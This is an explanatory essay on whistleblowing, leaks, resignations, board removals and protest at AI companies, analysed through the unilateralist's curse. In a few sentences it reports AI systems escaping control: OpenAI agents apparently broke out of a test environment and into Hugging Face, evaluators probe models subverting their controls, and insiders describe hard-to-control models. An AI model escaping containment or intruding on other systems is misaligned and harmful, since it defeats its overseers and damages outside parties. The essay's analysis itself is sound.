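# Acting alone over AI safety: whistleblowing, leaks, resignations, board interventions and protest at AI companies

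## Who acts alone, and what they can do

People who work at AI companies, or who follow them closely, sometimes conclude that a company is endangering the public. A few then act without the agreement of colleagues or superiors. They report the company to a regulator, pass documents to a journalist, resign with a public explanation, dismiss the chief executive or block the entrance to an office. Each of these is a unilateral action, meaning one that a person or small group can take on their own judgement and that affects many people who had no say in it.

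### The companies and the people inside them

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the well-known disputes have involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete with them.

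Researchers at these companies design and train the models. Safety staff, many of them also researchers, test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs that a model is working against its developers' intentions, and build monitoring that might catch such behavior. Executives decide what to build and when to release it. Directors sit on the board, which can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Any of these people, or a contractor or former employee, is an insider if they have non-public knowledge of the company.

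The number of insiders has grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to figures from its stock-market filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Each new employee with access to sensitive material is one more person who could act alone.

Few of them have any formal say in running the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures meant to limit commercial pressure, and both structures give power to a small number of people. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later opened a for-profit subsidiary. The non-profit's board still controlled that subsidiary in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders'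 financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Other employees receive a special class of share that carries a vote only on limited matters.

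Outsiders see little of the evidence. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, but lets them redact trade secrets and security details. For models used only internally, developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from California's public-records law. The public may therefore not learn of a danger in an unreleased model unless the company or someone with inside knowledge discloses it.

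### The people around them

An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a company admits to test its models or check its safety practice. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would admit four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may also talk to the staff who do the work.

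Apollo cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction or a refused attestation limits its conclusions. An employee who hopes to warn the public through an evaluator therefore needs either the company's confirmation or evidence that the evaluator can find for itself. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but judged it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

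Regulators can compel companies to provide things that evaluators have to negotiate for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law on what companies tell investors and its own rules against contracts that discourage people from reporting to it. California's attorney general receives reports from AI company staff and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", including one in July in which OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

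Journalists and campaigners have no such powers and depend on publicity. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives them a large role. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* he argues that events now move too fast to wait for legislation, and that companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains. If companies do fear this, an exposé works partly by influencing the insiders who read it. Protesters have the least access of all and usually know only what is public, but they have signed no contract with the company and hold none of its shares.

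### What binds an insider

Confidentiality terms are contract clauses and company rules that forbid staff to disclose what they learn at work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. It classes taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft, unless the law protects the act. On the web page that accompanies the policy, OpenAI tells former as well as current employees that they may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and gives national security as a reason.

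A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because the signer promises not to criticise the company at all, even with facts that are already public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong one and put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It then dropped such clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic also removed the clauses from its standard agreements.

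Equity still constrains employees in other ways. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares or options that vest, which means employees earn them by staying for a set time. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of about $98 billion, and employees could already exercise options worth about $50 billion of that. Much of the rest depends on continued employment. Even vested shares can take time to sell. After the company's stock-market listing, certain holders could transfer 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and a further 35% after the release of its annual results. An employee who issues a warning before she can sell may lower the price of her own shares.

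Security rules limit the evidence that staff can gather. OpenAI forbids them to bypass access controls, set up unauthorised communication channels or move internal information out of the company. Such rules also serve safety, because they help protect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The weights are in effect the model itself, and California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as intruders. But a person who copies a document to prove that a danger exists can also break these rules. OpenAI cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, while the researchers linked the dismissals to their safety work (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

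OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, according to the OpenAI policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a mild deference norm, a rule or custom of giving weight to, or yielding to, the judgement of others who could have acted and did not. The advice is sensible for most workplace quarrels, but it is harder to follow when an employee doubts the debate itself, since they may have no way of knowing what the decision-makers heard.

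### Six forms of action

The steps below run roughly from the quietest to the most confrontational. Whistleblowing is when an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It covers the first two steps and can overlap with the next two.

1. An internal report takes a concern to a manager, a compliance office or the board. Shortly before her dismissal in January 2026, a senior safety executive at OpenAI objected to a product launch; the company denies that the two events were connected.
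2. A report to a regulator takes the concern to a public authority. By July 2024 whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, a step covered in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.
3. A public resignation joins departure to an open statement that the company's conduct is the reason. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 with a newspaper essay criticising its advertising strategy, one of several exits in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).
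4. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential material, usually anonymous and usually to the press. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published unnamed insiders' accounts of unreleased models that were hard to control, which IBTimes UK summarised in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.
5. A board removal dismisses the chief executive by a vote of the directors. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023.
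6. A blockade obstructs a company's premises. It is a form of direct action, protest that obstructs or confronts its target, and so goes further than an ordinary demonstration such as the protest at Anthropic that Zvi Mowshowitz announced in *AI #195* for 19 November 2026.

Real cases do not always fit one category on the list. Anthropic had been showing a draft federal AI bill to others before its text leaked, so the source may not have been an insider. An employee who tells an approved evaluator more than the company wanted to share has done something between an internal report and a leak. People who could each act alone sometimes take collective action instead, as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in June 2024 with an open letter on the right to warn the public.

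### Three questions to ask of any step

The list orders the steps by how much attention they attract, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistaken step could do. It helps more to ask whether a step passes on information or brings about an outcome, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the person had formal authority, meaning the legal or constitutional right to take the decision regardless of who was consulted.

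| Step | Information or outcome? | Can anyone undo it? | Formal authority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal report | Information | Largely | Yes |
| Report to a regulator | Information | In part | Yes, within legal limits |
| Public resignation | Both | The departure perhaps, the statement no | Yes to leave; contracts limit what the person may say |
| Leak | Information | No | No |
| Board removal | Outcome | Formally, yes | Yes, if the directors follow the company's rules |
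| Blockade | Outcome | Mostly | No |

Someone who discloses information usually leaves the next decision to whoever receives it. A regulator can read a complaint and do nothing, whereas a board that dismisses a chief executive has already made the decision. But some disclosures have direct effects that nobody can reverse. If someone published a model's weights, anyone with the computers to run the model could use it, and a regulator could not take it back.

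Some of these actions are easier to reverse than others. A compliance officer can close a mistaken internal complaint, and an office entrance reopens when protesters leave. A report to a regulator cannot be taken back, but the regulator can keep it confidential, whereas a newspaper story stays public. Altman returned soon after his removal, when 95% of staff had signed a letter demanding his reinstatement, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. His return could not restore the earlier relations between the directors, the executives and the staff. Even if a company can reverse an action, the consequences may be permanent for the person who took it. AIWI warns that internal policies create few rights an employee can enforce, because standard US contracts let an employer dismiss staff at will. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of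 corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most people who report anything may do so internally.

An employee doesn't need anyone's permission to go to a regulator, and OpenAI tells its staff that they are always free to do so without notifying the company first. Leakers and blockaders have no such authority, but they may still be right about the danger. Having the authority to act doesn't make a decision wise or less unilateral. The directors who removed Altman had that authority, but a handful of people still decided a matter that affected hundreds of employees and many more people outside the company.

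The dispute over all these steps starts from the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step on their own fallible judgement, the step will tend to be taken too often, and the person who takes it may be the most mistaken member of the group. But a rule against acting alone may benefit people with something to hide.

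## The unilateralist's curse as an argument against acting alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the curse and argued that it arises even if nobody involved is selfish or biased. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The three philosophers leave open whether this was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made one when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

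### The model and its assumptions

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Each of several people can take the step without the others' help or consent.
2. All of them want the common good, and the value of the step does not depend on who takes it.
3. Nobody knows that value. Each person has a private estimate, which may be too high or too low, and one person's error tells you nothing about another's.
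4. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive.
5. One person is enough to make the step happen.

A harmful step will still happen if the highest estimate of its value in the group is above zero, however low the others are. As a group grows, the average of many independent estimates tends to approach the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it. If each of N people independently has probability p of mistaking the harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This approaches 1 as N grows, unless the step is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. Beneficial steps don't have this problem, because somebody will nearly always see the benefit and act.

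Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. A person acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that if everyone did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often. People can comply by sharing evidence and reasoning, by lowering their own estimates, or by leaving the decision to the group or one of its members. Someone who leaves the decision to others can still disagree with them, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In theory, even letting only the tallest person decide would work, because height is unrelated to optimism. The principle is a deference norm, but it does not forbid acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it seems to count against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, unless the views of outsiders are also included.

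### Five insiders and a document

Suppose that five employees of an AI company each have a copy of a document about a dangerous model. Publishing it would do more harm than good, perhaps because it explains how to get round the model's safeguards. On an arbitrary scale, the value of publishing is −1. Each employee estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if the estimate is above 0.

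Each employee has a 15.9% chance of publishing by mistake, which happens if her error is greater than 1. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841^5, or 42.2%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 57.8%. With twenty employees, it is 96.8%. Each employee's judgement is as good as before, but the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16 and the highest of twenty about +0.87, although the true value is −1.

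To bring the probability back to 15.9%, each of the five must publish only if their estimate is above about 0.83. With that threshold, a document that would do good, such as one worth +1, would still usually be published.

| Who can publish, and when | Someone publishes a document worth −1 | Someone publishes a document worth +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One employee, if estimate is above 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
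| Any of five, if estimate is above 0 | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| Any of twenty, if estimate is above 0 | 96.8% | over 99.9% |
| Any of five, if estimate is above 0.83 | 15.9% | 98.5% |

Five cautious employees publish the harmful document no more often than one employee deciding alone, and they are far less likely to withhold the good one. A majority vote would reduce mistaken publication to 3.1%, but the higher threshold works even if the five cannot talk to each other. The example therefore supports a higher threshold for acting alone, which is a much weaker restriction than a ban.

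The effect is weaker when the harm is large compared with the errors in people's estimates. If publication were worth −3 and the errors stayed the same, at least one of the five would publish only 0.7% of the time, because few people would misjudge something so harmful. Better judgement also weakens the effect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns for the interests of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult step correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten avoid a harmful step is about 35%. If outside criticism and internal checks raised each organisation's accuracy to 97%, the chance would rise to about 74%.

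### Reasoning as if everyone else had declined

Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. If several companies bid for an oil field and each has an imperfect estimate of the oil in it, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated most, and will therefore probably pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder considers what the field would be worth if every rival had made a lower estimate, and reduces its bid accordingly.

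The employee with the document can do the same before she has heard from anyone. Her choice matters only if the other four do not publish, since otherwise the document is out whatever she decides. So she should ask what publication would be worth if the others had all considered it and declined. In that case her estimate is probably the highest of the five, which is a reason to think it too high.

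Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this calls for if the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve around zero, so that good and bad steps are equally common. The best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0 when only one person could act, 0.54 when two could, and 1 when four could. These thresholds maximise the average result over good and bad steps together, whereas the 0.83 above was chosen only to restore the error rate of a single employee.

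But the other employees can reason in the same way. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, offers a simple case to test this on. Each person sees a green light if the step seems good and a red light if it seems bad, and a green light is right 75% of the time. Suppose that red lights are equally reliable, that good and bad documents are equally common, and that wrongly publishing does as much harm as wrongly keeping silent.

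Suppose an employee sees a green light. If each of her four colleagues would publish on seeing green, their silence means that they all saw red. With one green light and four red ones, the chance that publication would do good is 1 in 28, or 3.6%, so she should keep quiet. But if all five reason this way, they will keep quiet whatever they see. She then can't infer what the others saw from their silence, so her green light is again 75% reliable and she should publish.

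So it is not stable for everyone to publish on green, nor for everyone to stay silent. If all five employees follow the same strategy, the stable one is for each to publish at random about 43% of the time when they see green. Game theorists know this kind of result from Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries that must be unanimous. Under this strategy, the chance that at least one of the five publishes a harmful document is also 43%, compared with 76% if each always publishes on green. As the group grows, the chance under the random strategy settles near 42% instead of climbing towards 100%.

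So harm becomes almost certain in a large group only if its members follow their own impressions without asking why nobody else has acted. The curse is therefore a problem of naive judgement more than of unilateral action as such. But rational employees still do badly. The five would also fail to publish a good document 14% of the time. Across good and bad documents, they would be wrong 29% of the time, worse than the 25% for a single employee with one light.

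Even to apply this result, each person must know how many others could act and how reliable their evidence is, and must trust them to follow the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, and so prefer simpler rules. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that the reasoning may need to change when several people's actions make a difference only together. An employee deciding whether to sign an open letter could wrongly conclude that her signature is pointless because no single signature changes the outcome.

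*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave in practice, with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer replication of one experiment, describes the game. One of two boxes holds a reward, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private signal of known reliability and decides whether it is strong enough to justify insisting. Across the experiments, people usually imposed their choice too often, acting when it looked only slightly better on their own information. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high. An AI insider with rare access to a serious secret may be in that position, so she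 may need less correction than the basic model implies.

### Where other safeguards already exist

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory and asked where it matters in practice. He thought institutions often make the correction that individuals fail to make. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless will probably fail, but a market economy gains from having many people try. Governments negotiating a treaty share their estimates before any of them acts. His argument depends on institutions having adapted to past mistakes and being able to catch new ones in time.

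Armstrong named three areas where that is doubtful, and placed future AI in all of them: small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated activities, and new technologies. His warning applies to companies at least as much as to their critics, since he wrote that a large technology company able to give an innovation to many people at once should not rely on its own first judgement. For insiders, the advice depends on whether someone else will check what they release before it is acted on. A complaint to a regulator is like the malaria drug, because investigators can examine it before they do anything, but there is no such check once model weights are published.

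### When one person can block a step

The curse also applies to steps that need everyone's agreement, because any one person can block them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. They treat blocking as formally equivalent to acting, and their principle covers both. If publishing the document were worth +1 and required the consent of all five employees, at least one would wrongly refuse 57.8% of the time. Under the principle, someone tempted to block should imagine that everyone else has approved the proposal. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the same point about people who can veto something on a group's behalf.

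The choice between these rules matters even if nobody makes a mistake. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models an organisation whose members differ in how much risk they like and must decide whether to take a bet that wins or loses 10. The organisation takes the bet if the chance of winning is at least 11% when any one member can accept for the group, but at least 73% when all must agree.

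Few insiders can block an AI launch alone. Executives can overrule an employee who tries, and California's SB 53 doesn't give her a veto. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that SB 53 requires companies to report on their mitigations but not to halt deployment. Even if she persuades her company to wait, its competitors can still release something similar.

If several companies can build a dangerous model, the one that rates the risk lowest is likely to release it first, and the others' caution will not protect the public. That company is in the same position as the employee who publishes. It could equally be called a blocker, since it prevents restraint that requires every company to take part. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), industry leaders were coming to agree in July that a slowdown might be needed, but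 no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.

However, the company may not have misjudged anything. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms may keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, even after its expected value has turned negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Asking such a firm to correct for its optimism would achieve little. Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may launch too early to gain an advantage, or wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

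The curse does apply to a critic who can stop a launch by herself if many others could have stopped it too. If twenty people could each halt a release worth +1, at least one of them would do so by mistake 96.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the problem is worse for steps that nobody can reverse. A company cannot recall a model whose weights are public, but it can usually end a delay, though it may have lost money or customers in the meantime. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against launching a dangerous model than against objecting to the launch, unless the objector really has a veto or plans something equally hard to undo.

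### How well AI insiders fit the model

To apply the model, an employee needs to know how many people could have taken the step, and she seldom does. Many of her colleagues will never see a given test result, while a contractor or former employee may have a copy. The people able to act may also be unrepresentative. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to take a step only because they thought it a bad idea and never prepared for it. At an AI company the opposite can happen, if the staff most willing to raise an alarm have already resigned and no longer see new evidence.

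The errors of those who remain are unlikely to be independent. Colleagues may have similar training, read the same internal evaluations and discuss them together. If the five employees' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability of a mistaken publication would fall from 57.8% to about 41%. If all five always made the same error, the probability would be 15.9%, the same as for one employee, but a vote among them would then be no better than one person's opinion.

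A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay defending unilateral action, imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Anything the guru favours appears to have majority support, though only one person has thought about it. A safety researcher whose forty colleagues disagree with her should therefore find out how much independent evidence they have between them.

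People inside AI companies also have different values. Some think faster progress is worth risks that others find intolerable, and more evidence about the document would not settle that disagreement. A colleague who declines to publish may be acting on different values or protecting the value of her shares, so her refusal may be weak evidence of whether publication serves the common good. The person who does act may also have mixed motives, such as a grudge or a wish for attention, and a higher threshold for acting does not remove them.

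Differences in ability and temperament make the curse worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that the basic model is unrealistic in treating an action as equally valuable whoever takes it. People with poor judgement or a high tolerance for risk are more likely to act when they should not, and they may act less competently. People also tend to overrate their own ideas. A careless insider could leak details that a more careful one would have removed, even if both had the same reason for going to the press.

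The case for deferring to colleagues also depends on why they are silent. The employee who saw a green light inferred from her colleagues' silence that they had all seen red, which left only a 3.6% chance that publication would do good. Suppose instead that fear for their jobs or shares would keep each of them quiet nine times out of ten even after a green light. Each colleague's silence would then be almost as likely after a green light as after a red one, and the chance that publication would do good would be 71%. An employee at a company that punishes dissent therefore has much less reason to defer to colleagues who say nothing.

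In the model, everyone's estimate is also equally reliable, but an employee who ran a safety test may know far more about it than colleagues who read a summary. If her error had a standard deviation of 0.25 and theirs were still 1, the best weighted average of the five estimates would give hers 80% of the weight. Managers or security staff, however, may know things she doesn't that affect the value of publishing, such as whether a repair is already under way or whether an attacker could use the details. If she can ask them safely, their reasons will help her more than a count of how many people disagree.

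## Whether disclosing a danger is the same as deciding what to do about it

An employee who sends a worrying test result to a regulator has acted on her own judgement, but she has not halted a model or published anything. The regulator still has to decide what to do, and now has information it lacked before. This is the main reply to applying the unilateralist's curse to whistleblowing. The decision moves from the person with the highest estimate of the value of acting to someone who can find out what others estimate. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* summarized the idea as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Reporting also shares evidence, which is one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose.

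### What changes when someone else decides

A variation on the earlier example of five employees shows how much a report helps. The errors in their estimates are the same, but the disputed step is now halting a model's release. Halting the release would do more harm than good, with a value of −1. If any of the five could halt it alone, at least one would do so by mistake 57.8% of the time, as before.

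Now suppose the employees can only report their worries to a regulator. The regulator makes one independent estimate, no more accurate than theirs, and halts the release if that estimate is above 0. A mistaken halt now requires two errors, one by an employee and one by the regulator, and its probability falls to 9.2%. With twenty employees, the probability is 15.4%. It never exceeds the regulator's error rate of 15.9%, however many people can report.

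| Who decides | A halt worth −1 goes ahead | A halt worth +1 goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the five employees, alone | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| A regulator, on its own estimate, after a report | 9.2% | 84.1% |
| A regulator, on the average of all five employees' estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The last row is the best case, and it requires the regulator to question the employees who did not complain as well as those who did. In the middle row, the regulator has only one rough estimate and will wrongly reject about one useful halt in six. Reporting counters the curse only if the recipient makes its own judgement, because if the regulator simply adopts the view of whoever reports, the rate of mistaken halts returns to 57.8%.

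### When telling is close to deciding

Disclosing a danger can nearly decide the response when the people told are very likely to act in one way. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and according to Bostrom and colleagues this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat only passed on information, and others chose to build the bomb, but in wartime they were unlikely to choose anything else.

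The person who reports a danger also chooses what the recipient sees. Suppose a model passes 17 of 20 safety tests and a worried employee sends the regulator only the three failures. The documents are genuine, but they make the model look more dangerous than the full results would, and the regulator's estimate of the danger is no longer independent of hers. A regulator can correct for this by demanding the other 17 results, but people who read about the failures in a newspaper can't.

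Companies also choose which facts to disclose, usually from a stronger position. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) describes how firms that design AI systems know far more about them than the public does, partly because the law protects the systems as trade secrets. Discussing discrimination, she notes that people may not know that an algorithm has kept them from seeing a job advertisement. So even a one-sided report can leave a regulator better informed than the company's account alone would.

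A harder objection is that the information may do the damage by itself, even if nobody who receives it makes a decision on the public's behalf. Bostrom and colleagues point out that disclosure is sometimes the action in dispute. They imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the scientists think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon spread.

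The harm a disclosure could do depends on which facts an insider passes on. News that a company skipped a safety test is of little use to an attacker, unlike a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. If rivals hear that an expensive training method has worked, they know where to spend their money, even without the technical details.

An employee can report a danger without handing over most confidential material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how staff might tell an international inspector that their own employer or government was breaking a treaty. The parties could agree in advance that staff may give high-level descriptions of a suspected violation and leads for further investigation, but not digital copies of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps the contents confidential. They could also limit what the inspector may ask, to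 stop inspections being used to extract trade secrets. An employee can do the same without a treaty by telling a regulator which test to ask for, without taking the files.

### From the manager's office to the newspaper

Reporting a danger to a manager is the clearest case of disclosing it without deciding what to do about it. The information stays among people who are already bound to keep it confidential, and a mistaken warning wastes some time and may lose some goodwill, so the unilateralist's curse is almost no reason to avoid making a report. The greater risk is that a sound warning goes no further, since each manager in the chain can block it alone. If three managers would each pass on a sound warning 80% of the time, only about 51% of such warnings would reach the top.

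The board can overrule those managers, and its members owe duties to the company that an outsider does not. Reporting to the board also keeps dangerous details inside the company. But directors depend on executives for much of what they know, so a single vivid report may carry more weight than it should. Directors can also take drastic action in response, including dismissing the chief executive. If an insider goes to directors who have already lost confidence in the management, and chooses evidence to fit that view, she is close to taking part in the decision. She can reduce that risk by giving the same evidence to the whole board and naming colleagues who disagree with her.

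The case for treating disclosure as separate from decision is strongest when an insider reports to a regulator with legal powers and technical staff, because it can compel the company to answer and can keep the report confidential. A mistaken report mainly takes up investigators' time, though this becomes a serious problem if there are many. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Critics of the SEC's programme estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An overloaded regulator may ignore a sound warning, and one without experts may have to take the whistleblower's word or the company's. An insider should therefore be readier to report to a regulator than to act alone, but she should still be careful about what she sends.

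Going to the press is the hardest of the four to defend on this ground. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) says that going public through the media raises more ethical questions than reporting internally or to a supervisory authority. An editor decides whether to publish, and may check the facts and remove dangerous details. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that editors also face the unilateralist's curse, since one willing outlet is enough to make a secret public. An insider who sends the same file to five newspapers creates a second group of people, any of whom can publish it alone. After publication, investors, rivals and attackers can respond before any authority has examined the claim, and nobody can withdraw it.

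Publicity can still make officials act when they otherwise would not. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests against the Tuskegee study, in which the service left Black men with syphilis untreated. He then took the story to the *Washington Star*. In 2018, Christopher Wylie broke his confidentiality agreements to describe how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed, as Katyal recounts. In both cases the public needed to know that something had happened, and the harm did not depend on a technical secret that readers could copy.

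### When is disclosure justified?

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed the best-known conditions. TU Delft uses them in its course material, and Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* gives a shorter version. In outline, they are:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
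3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

The first three conditions make disclosure permissible, and the last two turn it into a duty.

A researcher might have troubling test results and fear that her company's next model will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and she knows of no illegal act. Her position need not be unusual. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that conduct can pose a risk and breach a company's own policy without breaking any law.

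De George's first condition is hard for her to meet, because she can't say that the model *will* do harm. If a serious risk is enough, whether she meets the condition depends on how large she thinks the risk is. She may put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a colleague at 0.1%, and the curse is a reason to distrust private estimates like hers. She can satisfy the second and third conditions by taking her concern up to the board, though managers who hear her out and disagree are in a different position from managers who are hiding a fraud. Her documents prove what happened in the tests but not her forecast, so she probably fails the fourth condition. On this account she may be permitted to speak publicly, but she has no duty to.

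The philosopher Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that this standard theory does not fit the facts. The theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little harm to oneself. Yet whistleblowers often suffer badly, some of the wrongs they expose do no such harm, and many fail to prevent anything. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and some of his cases. In his own account, the duty comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. Davis tested this account on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The astronauts were already dead, so Boisjoly's testimony could not save them, but he could still refuse to be part of a false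 account of why they died.

An AI researcher can appeal to complicity as a reason to speak out, since her own work may help to build the model she fears. She does not have to show that speaking out will stop it, but she does have to show that the company is doing wrong, and her colleagues may think it has made a reasonable judgement about an uncertain risk. If exposing the public to a 5% chance of catastrophe without its consent is wrong in itself, she has a case even though no law forbids it. But if it is wrong only because the company misjudged the risk, she has to defend her forecast. Complicity also gives an outside evaluator with the same evidence much less reason to speak, because the evaluator did not help to build the model.

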